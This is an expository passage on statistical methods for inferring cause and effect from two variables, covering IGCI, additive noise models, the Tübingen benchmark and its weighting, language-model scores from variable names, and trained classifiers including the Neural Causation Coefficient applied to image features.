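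The assumption of "uniformly at random" is IGCI's weak point, because a cause with a lopsided distribution can be densest where the function is steepest, even in the true direction. In simulations with 1,000 points and 100 repetitions per setting, Daniušis and colleagues found that IGCI was wrong every time when X was concentrated near 0 and f was a square root or cube root, both of which are steepest at 0. It was right every time with x² or x³, and concentrating X near 1 reversed both results. For randomly drawn curves with several bends, it was right in 85 to 100 per cent of noise-free trials, whatever the distribution of X. The condition is thus more plausible for irregular functions, where many chance matches between slope and density can cancel out, than for functions with a single bend, where one match can determine the result.

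The uniform distribution is also only one possible reference. An analyst can use a Gaussian instead, rescaling both variables to the same variance rather than the same range. Whichever reference is used, IGCI picks as the cause the variable whose distribution is closer to its reference. Suppose X is uniform, Y follows a bell curve cut off at three standard deviations, and an increasing function links them. IGCI then picks X as the cause if the reference is uniform, but Y if it is Gaussian. More data cannot resolve this disagreement. Mooij and colleagues compare choosing a reference to choosing a kernel in machine learning, and leave the question of how to choose unanswered.

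Daniušis and colleagues proved that sufficiently small noise in Y does not change the answer, provided that the noise-free score has the right sign. They warned that the method might fail completely with very large noise. Yet on 51 real cause-effect pairs, most of them quite noisy, it was correct 78 per cent of the time with the uniform reference and 76 per cent with the Gaussian one. They also tested it on water levels at 22 places along the Rhine, where upstream levels should influence downstream ones. IGCI got 82 and 84 per cent of the 231 possible pairs right. However, these pairs reuse the same 22 series, so they amount to far fewer than 231 independent tests.

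### The Tübingen pairs

The 51 pairs were an early version of CauseEffectPairs, also known as the Tübingen pairs, a collection that grew out of eight datasets for a 2008 competition. Mooij and colleagues described version 1.0, which has 100 pairs from 37 datasets. The pairs include age and wages, cement content and concrete strength, and apartment size and rent. Mooij and colleagues also ran a large comparison on the 95 pairs in which both variables are single numbers.

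Intervening would be the best way to establish each pair's true direction, but for many pairs the original system no longer exists or experiments are impractical. Mooij and colleagues instead chose pairs whose direction seemed clear from the meaning of the variables and how the data arose. They required a few hundred observations per pair and a significant causal relation, but accepted that confounding or selection bias might explain part of the dependence. Some directions are less obvious than that between altitude and temperature. For example, the benchmark lists national income per person as a cause of life expectancy, although better health could plausibly raise income too.

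Many pairs are near-duplicates. Seven of them relate the age of abalone to different measurements of the same animals. A method that gets one right will probably get the others right, so Mooij and colleagues gave each a weight of 1/7. In general, pairs from one dataset share a total weight of one.

They also simulated four collections of 100 pairs, with 1,000 points per pair. The default collection used randomly generated functions and distributions. The second added a confounder that typically influenced the variables as strongly as X influenced Y. The third had little noise, which should suit IGCI, and the fourth had a nearly Gaussian cause and roughly additive Gaussian noise. All four included measurement error in both variables, and the noise in the mechanism was generally not additive, so the simulations were not designed to favor additive noise models.

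Finally, they altered the real data slightly to see whether the answers changed. In separate versions, they rounded the more finely recorded variable, spread out rounded values, and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁹ to variables with a standard deviation of 1.

They measured performance by accuracy and by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Accuracy is the weighted share of correct answers when a method must choose a direction for every pair. AUC also takes a method's confidence into account. It is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with true direction X → Y gets a higher score for X → Y than a randomly chosen pair with true direction Y → X. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

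### What the comparison found

The additive noise method of 2008 was among the best overall. Its accuracy on the real pairs was 63 ± 10 per cent and its AUC was 0.74 ± 0.05. Across the real and simulated collections, the variants that used HSIC scored between 63 and 85 per cent, and the small alterations hardly affected them. A variant that compared entropies instead reached 69 ± 10 per cent on the real pairs, with an AUC of 0.68 ± 0.06, but these differences were not statistically significant. Variants that assumed Gaussian distributions did well on the nearly Gaussian simulations but little better than chance on real data.

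IGCI was much less dependable. With a uniform reference, its accuracy was close to chance on all the simulated collections. With a Gaussian reference, its accuracy ranged from below chance on the default collection to above 90 per cent on the collection with a nearly Gaussian cause. It did not do especially well even with little noise, apparently because many functions in that data were almost straight or not invertible.

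On the real pairs, the original versions of IGCI beat chance but fell short of the roughly 80 per cent accuracy that a 2012 paper by Janzing and others had reported. Mooij and colleagues suggest that the larger collection and stricter weights explain the difference. With the uniform reference, adding the tiny noise reduced two of the original versions to chance accuracy. Rounding is a likely reason. Rounded values often repeat, and the estimators skip repeats, but the noise turns each repeat into a gap of around 10⁻⁹. The logarithm of such a gap is about −21, so these gaps can dominate the average.

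One version of IGCI was accurate on the real pairs and robust to the alterations. It divides each variable's standard deviation by its range and picks the variable with the larger ratio as the cause. This rule gives the same answer if someone shuffles the y-values among the x-values, destroying any relation between them. It also fails on Y = X² with uniform X, where it picks Y because the ratios are about 0.289 for X and 0.298 for Y. Its success may therefore come from the kinds of variables in the benchmark. Some causes, such as the hour of the day or the day of the year, are spread evenly almost by construction. On the simulated data, the rule did no better than chance. Mooij and colleagues call the apparent success of some IGCI versions on the real pairs "somewhat of a mystery".

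The benchmark was also too small to show that any method worked. Mooij and colleagues had compared 37 methods, and the best of many methods can score well by luck. If 37 methods guessed independently on 37 independent pairs, the best would typically get about two thirds right. Many of the methods were close variants of one another, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. After correcting for the number of methods, Mooij and colleagues estimated that an accuracy of 65 per cent would need about 120 independent pairs to be significant, and they had the equivalent of 37. The additive noise method's consistent results on simulated data make pure luck unlikely, but its accuracy on real data remained very uncertain. Mooij and colleagues concluded that collecting more pairs was more important than developing new methods.

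### Scores in 2026

The collection has since grown to 108 pairs, and recent papers usually use 99 of them. Klippert, Huynh and Marx tested ten methods on these pairs with the recommended weights in *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (2026). Accuracy ranged from 46 to 77 per cent. The table shows six of the ten, along with an additive noise method that they tested separately. The first column of results is for simulated location-scale data, and the second is for the default simulation of Mooij and colleagues.

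| Method | Location-scale simulation (%) | Default simulation (%) | Real pairs, weighted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCHE (location-scale model, heavy-tailed noise) | 100 | 78 | 77 |
| QCCD (description length from quantile regression) | 96 | 62 | 77 |
| LOSCAR (location-scale model, pretrained network for regression) | 99 | 79 | 72 |
| LOCI (location-scale model, independence test) | 89 | 78 | 61 |
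| Additive noise model with spline regression | 12 | 74 | 60 |
| CAM (additive noise model, Gaussian likelihood) | 53 | 57 | 58 |
| SKEWD (location-scale model, skewed noise) | 100 | 54 | 46 |

Accuracy on simulated pairs is a poor guide to accuracy on real ones here. SKEWD was right on every simulated location-scale pair but scored below chance on the real pairs. The additive noise model stayed near its 2016 score of 63 per cent. Replacing its spline regression with a modern pretrained network raised its accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so better regression alone does not seem to be enough to improve it much. The best location-scale and quantile methods scored about 17 points higher, which suggests that allowing the spread of the noise to vary can help, although LOCI also allows this and gained almost nothing.

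Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a directed acyclic graph with additive heteroscedastic errors*, reported an accuracy of 0.711 for their method, almost the same as LOSCAR's 72 per cent. But they describe accuracy as a plain proportion and mention no weights, so near-duplicate pairs can count many times. They selected 99 pairs, but no whole number of pairs out of 99 gives 0.711. All five of their reported scores match whole numbers of pairs out of 97, so two more pairs probably dropped out. Two competing methods scored only 0.258, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, presumably because failing to choose a direction counted as an error.

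Weighting can also change the ranking within one study. Daniušis (2026), in *Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference*, introduced a method that checks whether points close together in one variable are also close in the other, and picks the direction in which this holds more strongly. Its accuracy ranked third of eleven methods without weights, at 68.4 per cent, and fifth with them, at 67.8 per cent. IGCI was one of the four methods with higher weighted accuracy. The confidence intervals of most methods overlapped.

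The new method replaces every value with its rank, which gives both variables the same even distribution, so it cannot use the shortcut of comparing standard deviations with ranges. A version that kept the original shapes of the distributions scored only 58.6 per cent. This is some evidence that the pairing of values in real data contains information about direction, and that the benchmark rewards more than differences between the separate distributions.

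Repeated use of the same pairs probably inflates the best published scores, though nobody can tell by how much without new pairs. Researchers can see how each design choice affects the benchmark, and a method that does badly on it is less likely to be published. Even small choices can change the score. In a variant of LOSCAR, accuracy on the real pairs fell from 69 to 64 per cent when Klippert and colleagues increased the number of points used to approximate an integral from 10 to 100. Daniušis guarded against tuning by setting the method's one adjustable parameter on 300 separately generated pairs. That prevents direct fitting to the benchmark, but it does not stop researchers from choosing ideas that earlier papers had found to work on it.

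IGCI's accuracy may have fallen from 78 per cent on 51 pairs because its early success owed something to luck, but the weights also changed, so the effect of luck cannot be isolated. The additive noise scores have barely moved in ten years. A cautious reading is that current statistical methods do better than guessing on these pairs, perhaps by 10 to 25 percentage points, and that the ranking of the leading methods is unsettled.

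### Answering from the names

Language models can score much higher without using the measurements. Kıcıman, Ness, Sharma and Tan reported in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023) that models from OpenAI reached 97 per cent on the Tübingen pairs when given the names of the variables. A model given the names "altitude" and "temperature" can use what people have written about mountains and weather, so it does not need to find an asymmetry in the data.

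Mooij and colleagues labelled the benchmark in much the same way, choosing pairs whose direction people could recognise from what the variables mean. A high score shows that the model has this common knowledge, or that it has seen the answers. The pairs and their labels had been online for years, and Kıcıman and co-authors found evidence that the models had memorised part of the benchmark. A score of 97 per cent also leaves little room for newer models to improve.

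For an analyst with named variables and a familiar subject, prior knowledge of this kind may well be more useful than any of the statistical methods. It does not help with two unlabelled columns, and it is least reliable where the causal direction is an open question. A fair test would need causal relations that researchers established by experiment after the model's training ended.

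## Learning the causal direction from examples, and looking for it in images

Additive noise methods and IGCI each rely on one kind of asymmetry that a researcher worked out in advance. An analyst who does not know how the data arose cannot tell which method to trust. In *Towards a Learning Theory of Cause-Effect Inference* (2015), Lopez-Paz, Muandet and colleagues proposed training a classifier to find the asymmetries instead. Each training example is a whole dataset, in effect a scatter plot, labelled X → Y or Y → X, just as a photograph might be labelled "cat" in ordinary image classification. After training on thousands of these examples, the classifier outputs a direction for a new scatter plot.

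The idea grew out of competitions that the machine-learning researcher Isabelle Guyon organised in 2013 and 2014. Most entrants computed a list of hand-picked statistics for each dataset and trained a classifier on them. *The Randomized Causation Coefficient* (Lopez-Paz, Muandet and Recht, 2014) describes an entry that used a generic representation of the data instead. The competition had 20,000 training pairs, mostly artificial, and in some of them the variables were independent or shared a hidden cause. The entry came third and won the prize for the fastest code. It scored 0.73 on a version of AUC in two minutes, while the winner scored 0.83 in thirty minutes. Lopez-Paz and co-authors suspected that some of the winner's statistics, such as the variance of Y or the number of distinct values of X, helped only because of biases in the competition data.

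### Two levels of sampling

Hand-picked statistics are also hard to analyse mathematically. The 2015 paper replaced them with a representation that allows a proof. The proof assumes a "mother distribution" that generates joint distributions together with their causal labels. One draw might be the joint distribution of altitude and temperature with the label "altitude causes temperature", and the next might be that of age and wages. The classifier receives only a finite sample from each joint distribution. Sampling therefore happens at two levels, with n joint distributions drawn from the mother distribution and m points drawn from each of them.

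Datasets differ in size and the order of their points is irrelevant, but most classifiers need an input of fixed form. A kernel mean embedding solves this by averaging a kernel over the data:

μ(z) = (1/m) Σⱼ k(zⱼ, z),

where zⱼ is the j-th data point (xⱼ, yⱼ). With the Gaussian kernel, k(z, z′) = exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²), the embedding is a smoothed version of the scatter plot, high wherever many points lie close together. Two different distributions always have different embeddings under this kernel, so the representation loses no information about the distribution. The embedding of a sample differs from that of the full distribution by an error that shrinks like 1/√m, and Lopez-Paz and colleagues prove that no faster rate holds in general.

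Their main theorem bounds the excess risk, which is how much worse the trained classifier does on new pairs than the best classifier of the same type. They measure risk with a loss that is easier to minimise than the error rate and never smaller than it. If every dataset has m points, then with probability at least 1 − δ

excess risk ≤ 4L·R(n) + 2B√(log(2/δ)/2n) + 4LL′[√(1/m) + √(log(2n/δ)/2m)].

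B is the largest possible loss, and L and L′ limit how abruptly the loss and the classifier's output can change. R(n) measures how easily classifiers of this type can fit random labels, and it typically shrinks like 1/√n. The first two terms therefore fall as the number of datasets grows. The last term falls only if each dataset has more points, so extra datasets cannot make up for small ones. The excess risk tends to zero as n grows, provided m grows faster than log n.

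The bound is too loose to guarantee useful accuracy in practice. With 10,000 datasets of 1,000 points, δ = 0.05 and L = L′ = 1, the last term alone is about 0.45, nearly the error rate of guessing. A small excess risk also does not ensure high accuracy if the best classifier is poor. In the linear-Gaussian case, for example, even the best classifier does no better than guessing.

### The working classifier

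Comparing all points with one another would take too long for large datasets, so Lopez-Paz and co-authors approximated the embedding with random features. They drew a random direction w and shift b, computed cos(w·z + b) for every point z, and averaged the results over the dataset. Repeating this for 1,000 random choices of w and b gives 1,000 numbers that describe the shape of the scatter plot. They did this for the x-values alone, the y-values alone and the (x, y) pairs, then trained a random forest on the resulting numbers. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees.

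There were too few real cause-effect pairs to train on, so they simulated 10,000 datasets of 1,000 points each. In each dataset, the cause came from a random mixture of Gaussians, the mechanism was a random smooth curve, and the noise was additive and Gaussian. Each dataset appeared twice, the second time with its columns swapped and its label reversed. To make the simulations resemble the test data, they tuned the settings until the simulated embeddings were close to those of the Tübingen pairs, without using the pairs' labels.

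The random forest classifier was right on 81.6 per cent of the 82 pairs then in use. A support vector machine reached 77.2 per cent. The theorem's conditions hold for the support vector machine but not for the random forest, so the theorem does not cover the best result. Tuning the simulations to the test pairs seems not to have been essential, because Lopez-Paz reports 82.5 per cent without it in his thesis, *From Dependence to Causation* (2016).

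It is less clear what the classifier learned. Two of its three sets of features describe each variable separately, so it could succeed partly by recognising which variable's distribution looks more like that of a cause. The simple rule that compares standard deviations with ranges did well on the same benchmark using only the variables' separate distributions.

### The assumptions move into the training data

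The theorem applies to new pairs from the same mother distribution as the training pairs. Nobody knows the mother distribution of real cause-effect pairs, and a simulation program generated the training pairs. Lopez-Paz writes in the thesis that the test data come from a different distribution, and that this may be why random forests, whose predictions tend to be more stable, worked best.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues had hoped that learning from data would greatly reduce the need to work out identifiability conditions in advance. The thesis more cautiously describes the approach as "reducing identifiability assumptions to learnability assumptions". A family of distributions is identifiable in this sense if the embeddings labelled X → Y can be separated from those labelled Y → X, and whoever writes the simulator decides which distribution gets which label.

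Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*, tested CSIvA, a transformer network that maps a dataset to a causal graph. They trained each network on 15,000 simulated two-variable datasets. Most of the trained networks made few errors on new data from the same kind of model. On an unfamiliar type of mechanism, for instance nonlinear data after training on linear data, their accuracy fell to about chance. Changing only the noise distribution had unpredictable effects.

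The most telling experiment by Montagna and colleagues uses the Gumbel example from Hoyer and colleagues, where a linear model in one direction and a nonlinear model in the other fit the same distribution. A network trained only on data from the linear model identified its direction correctly, and so did a network trained only on data from the nonlinear one. The two networks therefore assign opposite directions to the same scatter plot. A network trained on an equal mixture did no better than chance. No network could orient linear-Gaussian data either. The study tested only one architecture, but any classifier would be at chance on the Gumbel mixture, because the two models produce identical distributions.

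Their results also show that the approach can still be useful. Networks trained only on another kind of mechanism had an error rate of about 50 per cent on linear and nonlinear data, and training on several kinds reduced it to about 20 per cent. Cases like the Gumbel example are rare, so mixing identifiable models usually creates little ambiguity. A researcher can also simulate a plausible mechanism without first proving a theorem about it. However, the assumptions are then built into a large simulator, which makes them harder to check than the single equation of an additive noise model.

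### Larger simulators and larger networks

Recent models take the same approach with far more varied simulations, and most handle many variables at once. In *CDFM*, Qiao, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a network on linear, nonlinear, discrete and post-nonlinear mechanisms with many kinds of noise, and some of the simulations included hidden confounders. Their identifiability theorem still requires the assumption that no mechanism in the training collection can produce the same data distribution as another with a different causal graph. A collection that includes linear-Gaussian models violates this assumption.

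Varied training data has not solved the problem of transfer to real data. In *Test Time Training for Supervised Causal Learning*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined AVICI, an earlier network of this kind. It reached an AUC of 97.8 per cent on simulated data similar to its training set, but 62.3 per cent on real measurements of 11 proteins. PC, a standard method based on conditional independence, scored 67.1 per cent on the proteins. The same architecture did worse on new combinations of graph, mechanism and noise, even when its training data had included each component separately. The protein result does not show that trained models are generally worse than PC, because it concerns a single dataset and AVICI beat PC on simulated gene-expression data.

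Deng and colleagues propose generating a new training set for each test dataset, using graphs and mechanisms that fit that dataset well. This extends the approach of Lopez-Paz and co-authors, who tuned their simulator to the unlabelled Tübingen pairs. It reduces the mismatch between training and test data, but someone still has to choose which mechanisms to fit.

In *FoundCause*, Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) made the most direct recent comparison on two variables, testing their own network and several others on 102 Tübingen pairs, with and without the benchmark's weights.

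| Method | Type | Unweighted accuracy (%) | Weighted accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | trained on simulations | 76.5 | 68.4 |
| CDFM | trained on simulations | 67.6 | 57.4 |
| TabCausal | trained on simulations | 65.7 | 61.0 |
| AVICI | trained on simulations | 54.9 | 54.8 |
| Arrow | trained on simulations | 50.0 | 46.0 |
| HECI | designed for two variables | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| SLOPPY | designed for two variables | 60.3 | 69.8 |

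FoundCause leads clearly only when the pairs are unweighted, so much of its advantage comes from groups of similar pairs. The benchmark contains too few independent pairs to distinguish the top three weighted scores. FoundCause also still relies on hand-designed statistics. It receives 45 of them for each pair of variables, and when Blöbaum and colleagues retrained it without them, its average F₁ score for recovering causal arrows on 14 benchmarks with more than two variables fell from 0.53 to 0.17. For two variables, training on simulations is competitive with the older methods, but these results do not show that it is better.

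### The Neural Causation Coefficient

In 2016, Lopez-Paz and a partly different group of co-authors extended the use of a trained classifier from scatter plots of measured quantities to photographs. They asked whether a collection of photographs contains statistical traces of what causes what in the scenes. In a picture of a car on a bridge, the bridge is a cause of the car's presence in the sense that the car would have nothing to stand on without it, whereas the bridge would still be there if the car were removed.

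Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues (2016), in *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*, first built a new classifier, the Neural Causation Coefficient (NCC). For a dataset of m points it computes

NCC = ψ( (1/m) Σⱼ φ(xⱼ, yⱼ) ).

The function φ turns each point into a list of numbers. The sum averages these lists over the dataset, and ψ turns the average into a score near 0 for X → Y and near 1 for Y → X. The kernel method has the same structure, but here φ is a small neural network trained together with ψ, instead of a fixed kernel.

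Lopez-Paz and co-authors again simulated the training data, drawing causes from mixtures of one to five Gaussians and mechanisms from random smooth curves. This time they let the spread of the noise vary with the cause. On version 1.0 of the Tübingen benchmark, NCC classified 79 per cent of the pairs correctly, compared with 75 per cent for the 2015 method. The difference is about four pairs, too small to establish which method is better. But they chose the network's settings using simulated data alone, which makes the 79 per cent more credible.

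### Causal signals in images

The image study classifies features in two separate ways, by causal direction and by location. A causal feature is something in the scene that causes an object to be present, as a road does for a car. An anticausal feature is something the object's presence causes, such as wheels. These terms come from a 2012 paper by Schölkopf and colleagues, who argued from the independence of cause and mechanism that extra unlabelled inputs can help a learning algorithm predict causes from effects but not effects from causes. The classification by location separates object features, which respond mainly to what is inside the box that annotators drew around the object, from context features, which respond mainly to what is outside it.

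No image collection has labels for causal and anticausal features, so the researchers instead tested whether anticausal features tend to be object features. They predicted this because many effects of an object's presence are parts of the object. They expected little or no link between causal and context features, because a car's surroundings, for example, include both causes of its presence, such as the road, and effects, such as its shadow.

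The photographs came from MSCOCO, a large annotated collection, and showed objects from 20 categories, including cars, dogs, chairs and people. The experiment had four steps:

1. An 18-layer network, ResNet-18, computed 512 feature scores for every image, and a second network computed a score for each category.
2. For every category and feature, NCC received a scatter plot of the two scores across the images. That makes 10,240 scatter plots.
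3. For each category, the researchers selected the 1 per cent of features that NCC rated most causal and the 1 per cent it rated most anticausal, about five of each.
4. They blacked out the object in every image and measured how much each selected feature score changed. A large change indicates an object feature. They also blacked out everything except the object, to find context features.

In all 20 categories, removing the object changed the anticausal features more, on average, than the causal features. If each category were an independent coin flip, the chance of this would be 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. When the researchers selected the top 20 per cent instead, the pattern held in 16 categories, which would have a chance of about 0.6 per cent under the same assumption. They found no consistent pattern for context features. Ranking the features by correlation or its absolute value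 did not reproduce the result.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues conclude that image collections contain causal signals. The association looks real, but the figure of one in a million overstates the evidence because the 20 results are not independent. All 20 categories share the same 512 features, and the features selected for similar categories, such as cars and buses, probably overlap. The causal interpretation needs several further steps, each of which is open to doubt.

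The scatter plots show network scores, which stand in for real things such as wheels and cars. Lopez-Paz and co-authors argue that the scores correlate strongly with the presence of those things, so an apparent causal relation between scores suggests one in the scene. But a strong correlation need not preserve the finer asymmetries that NCC uses. The way the scores are computed is also a problem, because the second network was built on top of the 512 features. If it takes them as input, changing a feature score can change the category score, but not the reverse. "Anticausal" would then always be wrong as a description of the scores themselves. The researchers have to assume that NCC detects the relation in the scene despite the relation in the computation.

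The image data also differed greatly from NCC's training data. The simulated training pairs had one cause, one effect and no confounder, whereas photographs have many hidden common causes, and photographers choose what to include. The researchers acknowledge that they could not control for confounding or selection, and that the dependence between the scores was much weaker than in the original training data. They retrained NCC with shuffled, unrelated pairs to keep it from classifying independent variables as cause and effect, but this does not address confounding. NCC's 79 per cent accuracy on the Tübingen pairs shows that it can transfer to some real data, but Montagna and colleagues' later results for a different network give reason to doubt that it transfers to image scores.

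Even if NCC separates the features consistently, it may be doing so by something other than causation. Object features and context features could have differently shaped distributions, for example if a wheel detector responds strongly to a few images and a road detector responds moderately to many. NCC is sensitive to such shapes, and the comparison with correlation does not rule out this explanation. Testing it directly would require features whose causal role is known.

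Readers can roughly check NCC's answers for themselves in a preliminary experiment on pairs of object categories. The strongest relations in its output included "dining table causes chair" and "dining table causes bottle", which are plausible, since removing the table would probably remove both the chair and the bottle. The output also included "bus causes car" and "chair causes plant", which are much harder to defend.

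Lopez-Paz's thesis contains an earlier account of the same image study, so it is not an independent replication. Computer-generated scenes would allow a stronger test. A researcher could program which objects depend on which, remove one, and compare what disappears with the direction NCC infers from the images.
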